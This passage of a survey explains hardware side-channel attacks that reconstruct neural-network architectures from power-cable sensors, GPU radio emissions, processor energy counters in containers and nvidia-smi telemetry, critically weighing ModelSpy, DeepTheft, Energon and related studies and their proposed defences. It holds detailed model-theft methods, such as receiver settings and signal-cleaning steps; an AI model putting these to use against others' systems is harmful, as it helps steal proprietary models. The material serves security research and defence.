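Data-centre GPUs are harder to probe at the chip than the Edge TPU. The Edge TPU uses about 2 watts and processes one input at a time, so its layers run one after another. A data-centre GPU uses hundreds of watts and can't run without its heat sink, which makes the power cable a more practical place to measure. Maia and colleagues' results on the Titan V are encouraging because that card uses the same chip as the V100, a data-centre GPU. But many newer data-centre GPUs plug directly into a circuit board and have no cable of their own, so a sensor would have to measure each GPU's current elsewhere.

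Newer GPUs also finish each layer sooner. Maia and colleagues' sensor would take about 22 readings during the ReLU after the example layer on a V100, but only 9 or 10 on an A100. A faster sensor would help up to a point, but the voltage regulators and capacitors between the cable and the chip smooth out very rapid changes. On the Edge TPU, a typical layer lasted only 5 to 8 microseconds. A probe over the chip could easily follow layers this short, while the $3 sensor would have taken one reading every three or four layers.

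None of these three experiments included a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, although Xiao and colleagues' radio attack did. Transformers repeat one block many times, which should help an attacker, as it did with SqueezeNet. But a large model runs on several GPUs, so each cable would carry only part of the signal. Its operator also chooses the batch sizes, the software and what else runs on the GPU, all of which change the trace. In a data centre, an attacker therefore seems much more likely to recognize a familiar model running in a familiar way than to recover the hyperparameters of every layer.

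## Recovering layers by radio from several metres away

A power cable sensor has to sit within millimetres of the cable, usually inside the victim's computer, but radio emission can be picked up from much farther away. ModelSpy, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, recovers both the layers and their hyperparameters using only an antenna and a receiver that fit in a 20-litre backpack. The paper won a best paper award at the NDSS Symposium in 2026. ModelSpy builds on two earlier studies of the same kind of emission.

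### A clock signal that follows memory traffic

*Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested six consumer graphics cards, three from AMD and three from NVIDIA, and found that their memory clocks radiate strongly enough for a small receiver to pick up the signal several metres away. A GPU normally changes its clock frequency to suit the load, so the signal at any one frequency appears and disappears as the load changes. Zhan and colleagues used this pattern to identify which of 50 websites a user had opened, with up to 93.2% accuracy at six metres.

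Holding the clock at one frequency, an obvious defence, made the leak worse on NVIDIA cards. A second signal appeared at one eighth of the memory's data rate. The first signal only reveals when the GPU changes speed, while the strength of the second also tracks memory traffic from moment to moment. On an RTX 3060, accuracy at recognizing websites rose from 63.9% to 89.1%.

Running a neural network is enough to make this second signal appear. In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues reported in *CLAIRVOYANCE* that an NVIDIA GPU running a network settles at one high clock setting. At that setting, the memory of the RTX 2080 they used has a data rate of 13,600 megahertz, so they tuned their receiver to 1,700 megahertz. They placed the antenna two metres from the computer, first in the open and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition.

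Liang and colleagues identified the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 by eye. A convolution starts with spikes, swells into an arc and ends with a gap, while a fully connected layer looks even throughout. Normalizations and additions looked too much alike to separate, and ReLU and pooling layers were too short to see. But pooling shrinks the feature maps, so the researchers could infer a pooling layer when a convolution was suddenly much shorter than the one before it.

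They estimated the hyperparameters of a convolution from its duration. These are some of their measurements for an input of 64 maps of 224×224 points:

| Kernel | Stride | Filters | Duration (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 32 | 14,192 ± 363 |
| 3×3 | 1 | 64 | 27,479 ± 276 |
| 3×3 | 1 | 128 | 52,760 ± 247 |
| 5×5 | 2 | 32 | 25,517 ± 190 |
| 5×5 | 2 | 64 | 26,150 ± 300 |

Doubling the number of filters nearly doubles the duration for the 3×3 kernel, which makes those layers easy to distinguish. For the 5×5 kernel, it adds only 2.5%, so the attacker may need several recordings to be sure. He has to measure the durations because he can't calculate them. With maps of 96×96 points and 64 filters, a 3×3 convolution took more than twice as long at a stride of 2 as at a stride of 1, although a stride of 2 requires only a quarter of the arithmetic. The software had probably switched to a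 different method.

Liang and colleagues called their results preliminary and gave no overall accuracy. They showed that the layers of two networks are visible at two metres, but a person who already knew the networks' designs had to find the layers.

### A model of the signal

ModelSpy automates this. Xiao and colleagues treat the received signal as a carrier signal multiplied by the network's activity, and they write out both parts. The carrier is more than a single tone. Manufacturers make the clock wander slightly in frequency, because a steady clock would exceed the legal limits on radio emission at that frequency. This spreads its energy over a row of weaker tones, about 30 to 33 kilohertz apart. In simplified form:

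s_carrier(t) = Σ Aₙ · cos(2π(f_clk − n·f_m)t)

Here f_clk is the clock frequency, f_m is the spacing between tones and Aₙ is the strength of the nth tone.

The network's activity is a series of steps:

s_DNN(t) = Σ Bₘ · u(t − tₘ)

The function u is 0 before the time tₘ and 1 after it, so each term adds a step of height Bₘ when the memory traffic changes. On an ideal V100 with a batch of 256 images, the example convolution uses about 36% of the memory bandwidth for 0.95 milliseconds, and its ReLU then uses all of it for 0.46 milliseconds. The steps are +0.36 when the convolution starts, +0.64 when the ReLU starts, and −1 when the ReLU ends. If signal strength is proportional to traffic, the antenna receives the carrier at about a third of full strength during the convolution, at full strength during the ReLU, and hardly at all afterwards.

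ReLU, normalization, pooling and addition layers will be hard to separate because they all run close to the full memory bandwidth, which gives their steps similar heights. Only their durations and places in the sequence distinguish them.

Multiplying the two parts also spreads the signal over a wide range of frequencies, because an abrupt step contains many frequencies. Xiao and colleagues could therefore detect the same network running anywhere between 5 and 6 gigahertz, even though the memory clocks of all five of their GPUs ran above 6 gigahertz, the upper limit of their receiver. They chose 5 gigahertz because Wi-Fi uses much of the range above it.

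The formula probably doesn't account for all of this spread. It predicts that the signal's amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance in frequency from the nearest tone, so the signal would be about 100,000 times weaker one gigahertz away than 10 kilohertz away. Other components may therefore contribute at 5 gigahertz. Xiao and colleagues also list voltage regulators and memory refresh circuits as sources, and treat the memory clock as a representative one. The attack only requires the signal to follow the network's memory traffic, and their recordings show that it does, apart from small differences they attribute to other GPU activity.

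### From 8 megahertz to 10 kilohertz

The receiver takes 8 million samples a second, most of which contain more noise than signal. Xiao and colleagues clean them up in five steps:

1. Compare each sample with the median of a 0.1-millisecond window, and replace any that lies more than three standard deviations away. This removes short pulses from other electronics.
2. Rescale the whole recording to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the distance to the GPU matters less.
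3. Average over 800 consecutive samples, which is again 0.1 milliseconds.
4. Keep one value in every 800, leaving 10,000 readings a second.
5. Replace each reading with the median of itself and its two neighbours.

Averaging every 800 samples into one reading reduces random noise by a factor of up to 28, the square root of 800. It also makes the data manageable by shrinking the average recording, which lasted 0.12 seconds, from 960,000 samples to 1,200 readings.

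ModelSpy has coarser time resolution, with one reading every 100 microseconds, compared with one every 21 microseconds for Maia and colleagues at the cable. The example convolution would span nine or ten ModelSpy readings and its ReLU four or five. Xiao and colleagues made every layer run long enough to measure by using batches of at least 64 images, each at least 128×128 points. With a single image, the example convolution would finish in a small fraction of the time between readings.

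This matters for their main example attack, in which a thief records signals outside the office of a company that develops self-driving cars. He might catch the company running large batches during development, but a car on the road has little reason to collect 64 camera frames before reacting. Liang and colleagues kept far more detail, using a band 1.4 megahertz wide, and found the signal usable with one image at a time if the image had at least 96×96 pixels.

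### Three stages of reconstruction

The cleaned recording goes into a neural network with three stages. The first stage uses a transformer to represent each reading in the context of the whole recording. A transformer compares every point in a sequence with every other point, which would mean 1.44 million pairs for the recording's 1,200 readings. To reduce this work, three blocks of convolution and pooling first shorten the sequence by factors of 5, 2 and 2, to 60 points, or 3,600 pairs. After the transformer, three more blocks stretch the result back to 1,200 points.

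Each of the 60 points covers 2 milliseconds, which may include several layers. To preserve the boundaries between those layers, direct connections carry detail from each shortening block to the matching stretching block, bypassing the transformer.

The second stage is a simple classifier that labels each reading with a layer type. This is the layer segmentation.

In the third stage, 11 small estimators predict the hyperparameters, such as a convolution's kernel size or a transformer's number of attention heads. If a hyperparameter has only a few likely values, the estimator chooses among them. Otherwise, it predicts a number. It makes an estimate for every reading within the layer, and the most common value becomes the final estimate. For example, if seven of a convolution's nine readings produce an estimate of 3×3 and two produce 5×5, the final estimate is a 3×3 kernel.

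Maia and colleagues' classifier processed 2.7 milliseconds of signal at a time, while ModelSpy processes the entire recording. That should help with networks that repeat a block, because a clear stretch of signal can be used to interpret a noisy one elsewhere. But ModelSpy has no equivalent of the integer programming that Maia and colleagues used to make predictions for neighbouring layers consistent, though an attacker could add that step afterwards.

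### Learning from memory traces first

Training this network requires many recordings with a correct label for every reading. Labelling radio recordings takes a lot of work because the receiver and the GPU run on separate clocks. Xiao and colleagues therefore did most of the training on memory traces from NVIDIA's profiler, running on the attacker's own computer. The profiler can record reads and writes to the GPU's memory 10,000 times a second, along with the layer running at each moment, so a script can collect and label the traces automatically.

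They built 2,820 architectures. Some were variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT (a transformer that processes text), and others were random combinations of layers. They ran each one ten times on each of five consumer GPUs, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti:

| Purpose | Signal | Architectures | Recordings per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Memory traffic | 2,300 | 23,000 |
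| Fine-tuning | Radio | 260 | 2,600 |
| Testing | Radio | 260 | 2,600 |

Pre-training took 400,000 updates on memory traces, with random noise added to make them look more like radio signals. Fine-tuning took 2,000 updates on radio recordings. Pre-training raised segmentation accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%, which removed about two thirds of the errors, and raised hyperparameter accuracy from about 86% to 94%.

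The improvement is also good evidence for the mechanism, because training on memory traffic would hardly help with radio signals unless the two carried much the same information. DeepSniffer, which reconstructed layers from the memory traffic of each GPU kernel, took its measurements from the GPU's own counters and did not establish whether an outsider could get them. ModelSpy shows that an outsider with an antenna can follow the total memory traffic closely enough to find layers, but not see the addresses that DeepSniffer used to work out how they connect.

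### What 97.6% means

These are the average results over the five GPUs and 260 test architectures, with the antenna one metre away. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues adapted the magnetic attack of Maia and colleagues to radio signals:

| Measure | ModelSpy | Adapted magnetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation accuracy | 97.6% | 87.1% |
| Mean NLD | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Hyperparameter accuracy | 94.0% | about 80% |

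The comparison is little evidence of how well the magnetic attack works in its original setting, where its NLD averaged 0.118 on a different set of networks. The adapted version used a noisier signal at about a fifth of the original time resolution, and it trained only on the radio recordings. ModelSpy without pre-training had the same training data and scored 92.5%. About half of the full ModelSpy's lead in segmentation therefore comes from its better network design and half from pre-training on the memory traces.

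The gap between the first two rows matters more for what an attacker gets. ModelSpy mislabelled only 2.4% of readings, but its list of layers needed an average of 14 corrections for every 100 layers. Accuracy was above 92.3% for every layer type except linear layers, batch normalization, average pooling and addition. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on these four partly to short running times and partly to a shortage of training examples. Mislabelling such a short layer hardly lowers segmentation accuracy but counts as a full error in the NLD.

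The errors were unevenly spread over the families of networks:

| Variants of | Mean NLD |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

An NLD of 0.20 means about 20 edits per 100 layers. The standard ResNet-101 has 344 layers, counting every normalization, activation and addition, so a typical reconstruction would need about 69 edits. Normalizations and additions make up 137 of the 344 layers and are among the types ModelSpy labels worst. Xiao and colleagues mention that ResNet-101 runs in about 0.1 seconds, which allows fewer than three readings per layer on average. Convolutions take up most of these readings, and the final cleaning step removes any change that lasts only one reading.

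The 94% accuracy for hyperparameters is also per individual estimate. If a convolution has three hyperparameters and the errors are independent, all three are right in 83% of layers, and a ten-convolution network has every layer right only about 16% of the time. Accuracy was lower for linear layers (84.2%) and for LSTMs (78.3%), which run as many very short GPU kernels.

Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt four networks from their radio signals and trained the copies on CIFAR-10. Every copy came within one percentage point of its original's accuracy. The copies of ResNet-101 came within 0.4 points, even though reconstructions of its variants were the least exact, so similar accuracy is as weak a check on the reconstruction here as it was for the power-cable attack. ModelSpy doesn't recover skip connections either, so the attacker has to add ResNet's from general knowledge of that family of networks.

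None of the 260 test architectures appeared in the training set, so this is open-set reconstruction. But the same generator produced both sets, and a modified VGG in the test set may differ from one in the training set by only a few layers. Xiao and colleagues did not run the harder test of leaving a whole family out of training. Most of the test networks were also fairly small, and the recordings contained about 15 layers on average.

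### Distance, walls and unfamiliar equipment

Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions on the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 unseen networks for each:

| Condition | Segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Seven metres away | 42.3% | Not stated |

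The 97.6% accuracy was measured from one metre away, and Xiao and colleagues report the effects of distance and of walls separately. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), an article based on a press release from the Korean university KAIST, mentions the accuracy alongside the six-metre range and the walls, so a reader could easily take them for a single result.

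Distance and a concrete wall together could well defeat the attack. In open space, moving from five metres away to seven halves the signal's power, which was enough to reduce accuracy from 86.7% to 42.3%. Zhan and colleagues found that a concrete wall about 15 centimetres thick let through 14% to 37% of the power at lower frequencies, which usually pass through concrete more easily. An attacker five metres away behind such a wall would probably receive a weaker signal than one seven metres away in the open. A plaster wall would weaken the signal much less, since the one they measured let through at least 74%. Larger antennas can extend the range. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues got the attack to work from over ten metres away with a parabolic dish.

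The attacker also needs to know the victim's GPU generation and software library. When Xiao and colleagues trained on one GPU and tested on another from the same generation, segmentation accuracy averaged 91.6% within the 30 series and 85.5% within the 40 series. Across generations, it averaged 70.5%. A system trained on PyTorch scored 66.9% on networks running in TensorFlow, another widely used library, and one trained on TensorFlow scored 82.8% on PyTorch.

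Accuracies around 70% may be close to useless. In Maia and colleagues' recordings, convolutions made up 75% of the readings, so a classifier that labelled everything as a convolution would score 75%. The share may be lower in ModelSpy's recordings, which include transformers and LSTMs. Either way, a score of 70.5% doesn't mean that the attacker correctly identifies seven layers out of ten, and Xiao and colleagues don't report the NLD for these tests.

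An attacker can overcome some of this with more training data. When the training set covered both libraries, accuracy was 97.5% on PyTorch and 95.0% on TensorFlow. Fusing layers reduced accuracy little once the training set included the fused combinations, though the system occasionally misidentified normalization layers. Automatic labelling makes it easy to add such data if the attacker can get the same type of GPU and guess the victim's software. Zhan and colleagues noted that the set of memory clock frequencies can help identify the GPU from a distance.

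### Language models and servers

Of the attacks described so far, ModelSpy is the first to reconstruct transformers, and it reconstructed BERT more accurately than ResNet. There is much less evidence that it works on today's large language models. Xiao and colleagues show one example trace labelled ChatGPT and one labelled Llama, and say that the attention and feed-forward layers are detectable, but they don't report an accuracy for either model. OpenAI does not distribute the model behind ChatGPT, so that trace presumably comes from a related model that is openly available.

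BERT processes a whole text in one pass, as a language model does with its prompt. When a language model generates an answer one token at a time at small batch sizes, memory bandwidth limits the speed of nearly every layer, so memory traffic would stay close to its maximum and change less from one layer to the next. Reconstruction may therefore work better on the prompt phase.

Large models also don't fit on the cards in this experiment, which have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights would need at least nine of the 16-gigabyte cards. If each GPU runs different layers, an antenna several metres away receives all their signals overlapping. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating them with several antennas, but leave this to future work. Zhan and colleagues could tell two similar cards apart by tiny differences between their clocks. This might help separate the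 signals of two GPUs, but a data centre can have thousands.

All the cards in the three studies have memory chips on the circuit board, next to the GPU. Data-centre GPUs with HBM have much shorter memory connections, inside the GPU's package, and these may radiate less. Until someone measures the emissions from one of these GPUs, ModelSpy is mainly a threat to workstations and to small computers in accessible places, such as the roadside equipment that Xiao and colleagues mention.

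### Hiding the radio signal

One of the two defences Xiao and colleagues propose is to run dummy networks on the GPU alongside the real one, so that the antenna receives a mixture of signals. They did not test this against ModelSpy, and they acknowledge that it slows down the real work and costs money. In the experiments at the power cable, background work had to use nearly half the GPU to bring accuracy below 50%, which gives a rough idea of the overhead. Liang and colleagues suggest a variant that needs less computation: inserting many short layers, such as ten ReLUs in a row. Repeating a ReLU doesn't change the result, but it could mislead an attacker about the architecture.

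The other defence is jamming, or transmitting radio noise over the signal. Xiao and colleagues got an indication of its effect from an ordinary Wi-Fi access point transmitting near 5.18 gigahertz. The access point reduced segmentation accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4% when it was one metre from the victim's computer, but only to 96.6% at two metres. A jammer would therefore have to be much stronger than normal Wi-Fi traffic or much closer to the frequency the attacker uses. Since the attacker can choose any frequency in a wide range, the jammer would also have to cover that whole range, including the frequencies the building's own Wi-Fi uses.

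Shielding avoids these drawbacks in principle. Zhan and colleagues found that an all-metal computer case weakened the signal on some sides, but they could still receive it three metres away on many others. When they then taped shielding fabric to the case, the signal was hidden from simple inspection, but they recovered it by adding up the energy of about 120 of the clock's tones. However, they only needed to detect when the clock signal was present, whereas ModelSpy has to measure its strength. ModelSpy's performance falls sharply beyond five metres, which suggests that even imperfect shielding could shorten its range considerably.

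A more lasting solution would be for manufacturers to build GPUs that radiate less. When Zhan and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that it was continually looking for ways to reduce emissions and would take the findings into account. AMD replied that "no effective mitigations or fixes have been identified".

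## Power and temperature readings available to ordinary software

Processors and GPUs measure their own power, so an attacker doesn't always need a separate sensor. Intel's processors have an energy counter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which helps software limit a machine's power use. It keeps separate totals for the processor cores and the main memory, among other parts. A program can get a power trace by reading these totals repeatedly and calculating the difference between successive readings. NVIDIA's GPUs provide a similar power reading. Neither reading separates one program from another, so each includes the power used by everyone sharing the chip.

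Linux stopped giving ordinary users meaningful RAPL readings after researchers used them to attack cryptographic software. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that a program inside a container could still read the counter in the then-current version of Docker, a widely used container system. Many clouds run customers' programs in containers, which are isolated from each other but share one operating system. Gao and colleagues used the readings to reconstruct image classifiers running on the processor in a neighbouring container. They reported the gap in July 2023, and Docker's security team acknowledged it and planned a fix for that September.

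### One reading per millisecond

Gao and colleagues' DeepTheft had more readings per layer than Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor would get, even though the counter gave only one reading per millisecond and the sensor gave one every 21 microseconds. Gao and colleagues present the counter's low rate as the main difficulty, but each layer took longer to run because a CPU runs a network far more slowly than a GPU does and the attacker sent the network batches of 64 to 256 images. DeepTheft estimated hyperparameters from segments that averaged 1,024 readings, or about a second. The magnetic sensor would get only about 45 readings from the example convolution on a batch of 256 images if a V100 ran it at its ideal speed.

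With a single image, the average segment would shrink to between 4 and 16 readings. The attack therefore works best on a service that accepts large batches. Even then, some linear layers took up only one or two readings.

The attack first divides the trace into layers using a U-Net, a type of network originally designed to outline objects in images. The U-Net shortens the trace, passes it through a bidirectional LSTM, and stretches it back. ModelSpy later did the same with a transformer instead of the LSTM.

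Short layers need special treatment in training because the usual penalty adds up −ln(p) over all the readings, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct layer type. Suppose a convolution fills 1,000 readings with p = 0.99 at each, and a linear layer fills two readings with p = 0.1 at each. The penalty is about 10 for the convolution and 4.6 for the linear layer, even though the classifier has the convolution right and the linear layer wrong. Gao and colleagues added another penalty that averages the probabilities within each layer before taking the logarithm. This penalty is 0.01 for the convolution and 2.3 for the linear layer, so reducing it mainly requires correcting the linear layer.

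In a test with only 500 training networks, leaving out the added penalty lowered segmentation accuracy slightly, from 99.0% to 98.0%, but raised the normalized Levenshtein distance from 0.04 to 0.16. An LSTM alone, the design Maia and colleagues used, had a distance of 0.46 on these traces.

### From arithmetic to channel counts

Once the trace is in segments, seven more networks estimate the hyperparameters. Five of them choose from short lists, such as kernel sizes of 1, 3, 5 or 7. The number of output channels has too many possible values for a list, so Gao and colleagues estimate the amount of arithmetic in the layer instead, which is roughly proportional to the length of the segment. For square maps and kernels, the number of multiply-adds is:

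(C_in × K²) × (C_out × W_out²) × batch size

The attacker already knows everything in this formula except C_out. In the example layer, each output channel takes 64 × 9 × 3,136, or about 1.8 million, multiply-adds per image. If the attacker estimates from the trace that the layer performs 210 million multiply-adds per image, dividing gives about 116 output channels. Gao and colleagues then round to the nearest power of two, which gives the correct count, 128.

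The rounding turns any estimate between about 91 and 181 channels into 128, so for a layer with 128 channels, the estimated arithmetic can be 29% too low or 41% too high and the result will still be correct. But a layer with 96 channels would also come out as 128. Yan and colleagues' cache attack had a similar weakness, because it assumed multiples of 64.

### How far the accuracy carries over

Gao and colleagues trained DeepTheft on 10,000 networks and tested it on 1,152 others, including VGG and ResNet variants with up to 152 layers. The NLD averaged 0.0025, or one edit per 400 layers, and the average F1 score for hyperparameters was 99.6%. If the F1 scores are treated as accuracies and the errors are independent, the attack would get every kernel size, stride and channel count right in about 87% of networks with ten convolutions. The same calculation gave about 16% for ModelSpy.

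Using energy totals for both the cores and the memory helped considerably. With either one alone, the NLD was about 0.02, roughly eight times as high. This makes sense because a convolution mainly uses the cores, while a ReLU mainly uses the memory.

All these traces came from one computer, and the same generator produced the training and test networks. Other conditions gave more varied results:

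| Condition | Segmentation accuracy | NLD |
|---|---|---|
| Same processor, no other load | 99.3% | 0.0025 |
| Web server in a third container | 99.0% | 0.05 |
| Heavy load on the processor | 71.3% | 0.53 |
| Different Intel processor | 79.8% | 0.40 |
| Different processor, after retraining on 100 networks | 99.1% | 0.02 |

An attacker who trains on the wrong processor reconstructs the network poorly, but a small amount of new data fixes most of the problem. The web server reduced accuracy less than it appears to in the table, because the networks in that test had an NLD of 0.02 even without it. Running the heavy load as a defence would take a lot of computing power, and Gao and colleagues expect that repeated measurements would make it less effective.

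Information still leaks when RAPL is restricted, because processors also adjust their clock frequency to the load, and ordinary users could read that frequency directly. When Gao and colleagues retrained DeepTheft on frequency readings, again taken once per millisecond, it achieved an NLD of about 0.01. Turning off the automatic adjustment would stop this version of the attack.

There is less evidence from commercial clouds. Gao and colleagues could read the energy counter on six types of virtual machine on Amazon's cloud, all of a large size called 8xlarge, but not on the smaller ones they tried. They recorded the trace of one network there, and it looked like the one from their own computer, but they did not attack another customer's machine. A customer with an 8xlarge machine has such a large share of the server that there are probably few neighbours to spy on.

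### The staircase in a transformer's power trace

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports a GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds and utilization. The command nvidia-smi prints these readings and, on most systems, doesn't require administrator rights. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the command to study transformers, taking just seven readings a second.

The first test used a small translation model on a laptop GPU, a GTX 1660 Ti. The model had one encoder layer, which processes the whole sentence at once, and one decoder layer, which produces the translation one word at a time. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts during decoding. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew about 27.5 watts throughout.

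Chaudhuri and colleagues say the staircase appears because the decoder takes the words it has already written as input, so each new word requires more computation than the last. This is plausible for a model that reprocesses all the earlier words each time. Most language model software stores intermediate results to avoid this, which should make the steps smaller. Some of the climb may also come from the sensor. If it reports a recent average, the reading rises gradually even when the load jumps at once.

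Models with more layers produced more steps, but the steps don't correspond to individual layers. At seven per second, readings are 143 milliseconds apart, about 150 times as long as the example convolution takes on an ideal V100 with a batch of 256 images. A deeper model takes longer to produce each word, so more readings fall within one translation and more steps become visible. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they chose a low rate because faster sampling produced very short traces. This reason is strange because the rate doesn't change how long the model runs, and a lower rate captures fewer readings.

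### Eight language models and eight vision models

The main experiments used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, which ran each model continuously for 120 seconds. Each trace contained 840 power readings and 840 temperature readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 traces for each model, trained a small convolutional network on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated the training and testing five times with different splits.

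The language models were all publicly available:

| Family | Models | Encoder/decoder layers | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | small, base, large, 3b | 6, 12, 24, 24 | 8, 12, 16, 32 |
| Meta | NLLB 600M, NLLB 1.3B | 12, 24 | 16, 16 |
| MarianMT | opus-mt-en-fr | 6 | 8 |
| Google | MADLAD-400 3B | 32 | 16 |

The eight vision models came from Google (two), Meta (three), Microsoft (two) and Apple (one). The classifier first identified the family, and a separate classifier for each larger family then identified the number of heads or layers:

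| Task | Choices | Best split | Average | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of language model | 4 | 95.00% | 89% | 50% |
| Family of vision model | 4 | 91.25% | 84.75% | 37.5% |
| Heads in a T5 model | 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Layers in a Meta language model | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Heads in a Meta vision model | 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The paper's introduction reports accuracies of 95.00% and 91.25% for the two kinds of model, but these come from the best of the five splits. Each split had 160 test traces, so the classifier for language models made 8 mistakes in its best split and about 18 in an average one. The averages are the fairer measure, and they are still well above the accuracy an attacker would get by always guessing the most common family.

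The classifier could have earned its perfect scores by recognizing the four T5 models, without detecting the heads themselves, because no two of the models have the same number of heads. Detecting heads would probably be difficult. In a standard transformer, they divide up vectors of a fixed length, so using 16 heads instead of 8 leaves the large matrix products unchanged. The T5 models also differ greatly in size, which is much easier to see in the power trace.

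Chaudhuri and colleagues also built nine translation models, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 heads. They identified the number of heads with 100% accuracy. They did the same for the number of layers, except among the four models with 16 heads, where accuracy was 96.25%. Again, every model in the test had appeared in training.

### What two minutes of readings contain

Since the readings are too far apart in time to show individual layers, the classifier must rely on average power and slow changes, which mainly reflect how large a model is and how heavily it uses the GPU. The results fit this explanation. The classifier made no mistakes when distinguishing models within a family, which differ in size. It had more trouble identifying the family, which required grouping a small T5 with a 3-billion-parameter T5 and separating the larger T5 from a Google model of similar size.

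The smallest T5 and the MarianMT model have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, so confusing them could account for some of the classifier's errors. If the classifier does tell them apart, it must be using something else, such as the length of their outputs or how the software runs them.

Temperature adds little independent information, because the heat comes from the power. If a GPU starts cool and then draws P watts more than at idle, its temperature follows roughly this curve:

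T(t) = T₀ + R × P × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here T₀ is the starting temperature, R describes how well the cooler removes heat, and τ is the time the chip takes to warm up. Two models with the same average power would produce almost the same curve.

Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, because a hot GPU draws more power and would have distorted the comparison. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't need to do this, since the victim's model runs continuously. But a GPU that has been running a steady load for an hour is no longer warming up, so an attacker would see a steady temperature instead of a warming curve. That temperature also depends on the cooling and the room temperature. The experiments don't show how well a classifier trained on cold starts would handle a GPU that is already warm.

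Coarse measurements can be enough to recognize a known model. *InferNet* did so from totals for a whole run, without any time series, but those totals included the names of the GPU kernels, which reveal far more about a network than its power consumption does.

Chaudhuri and colleagues used the recovered details to build surrogate models, and about 93% of their adversarial examples fooled the two Google vision models they targeted. They didn't compare these models with surrogates of a different architecture. Maia and colleagues found that a surrogate from the same family often worked nearly as well as an exact copy, so the high success rate is weak evidence that the recovered details helped.

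### Other programs and other virtual machines

Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated the test while the GPU also ran large matrix multiplications. Average accuracy for language-model families was 89.25%, practically the same as without this load. Accuracy fell from 100% to 92% within the Meta family and from 100% to 87% within the T5 family. Adding up to four concurrent processes, or replacing the multiplications with an image classifier or a vision transformer, changed the results only moderately.

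The classifier is surprisingly robust to background work, even though a second program can add a lot of power to the reading, which should badly mislead a classifier that relies on average power. It is probably robust because Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained it on traces with the same background work. An attacker could do this only if he knew roughly what else was running, and the load from other users' programs would change over time. Background work reduced accuracy much more in measurements at the power cable, where Maia and colleagues trained only on recordings without it.

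Chaudhuri and colleagues' threat model has the attacker and the victim in separate virtual machines, each with its own part of a GPU under MIG. Their experiments don't match this, because the A40 doesn't support MIG. They also describe running models alongside other processes, but not recording the traces from a second virtual machine.

The argument that the attack would carry over is reasonable, since the power reading covers the whole GPU even under MIG. However, a virtual machine can read only what the provider's software passes to it, which may not include power or temperature. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that a program with an ordinary account on the same machine can recognize which of a few known transformers is running.

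### Model families on desktop and cloud GPUs

In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) used a free monitoring program to read the power sensors of an RTX 2060 in a Windows desktop 100 times a second while ten well-known convolutional networks classified images. Their best classifier identified the right network from these readings just under 83% of the time.

They also trained a classifier on seven of the networks and tested it on traces from 32 variants it had never seen, such as deeper or shallower versions of the same design, which Chaudhuri and colleagues did not do. It assigned at most 41% of the variants to the right family. Guessing at random among seven families would be right about 14% of the time, so the traces carry some information about the family, but far less than one would expect from the 83%. A company's network would be harder to classify if the company modified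 a published design than if it used the design unchanged.

In *Dissecting the Origins of the Power Side-Channel in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Arefin and Serwadda switched to nvidia-smi and sampled about 1,000 times a second. Sanjaya and colleagues report in a December 2025 survey that this work identified families and variants of convolutional networks on both local and cloud GPUs. But Arefin and Serwadda assumed that the attacker already had access to the system running the model, so the result doesn't show that one cloud customer can identify another's model. Sampling 1,000 times a second also doesn't guarantee 1,000 new measurements, because the driver may repeat a value until the sensor updates it.

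DeepPeep, an attack by Sanjaya and colleagues that also uses nvidia-smi, looks for the building blocks of compact image classifiers. It compares how power changes with batch size, first to narrow the network down to a group of designs and then to pick one within the group. The trends were similar on two NVIDIA GPUs, the Tesla P100 and the Quadro P4000, which suggests that differences between measurements may carry over to new hardware better than the power level itself. Training and testing the attack on separate machines would check this directly. *PAGE404* tested a memory-based attack this way, training on one cloud provider's GPU and testing on another's.

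### Restricting the readings

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that telemetry (readings of this kind) should be disabled for more security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Following this advice would prevent the scenario in the paper's threat model, because customers in separate MIG instances would no longer get the power reading. The advice doesn't cover ordinary GPUs that several users share without either feature.

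Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting only administrators read the power and temperature sensors, while utilization and memory use stay visible to everyone. This would remove the staircase but not the simplest clue, the model's size. Memory use alone would separate many of the models in their test.

Arefin and Serwadda propose defending against their own attack by limiting how often a program can run nvidia-smi, or by adding noise to the power consumption. A rate limit would make it harder to follow quick changes, but Energon needs only seven readings a second. Random noise would have to be strong, because most of it would average out over 840 readings. Blocking access to the readings is more reliable, at least against other customers, though the provider still needs them to manage power and cooling.

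## From structure to weights, prompts and outputs

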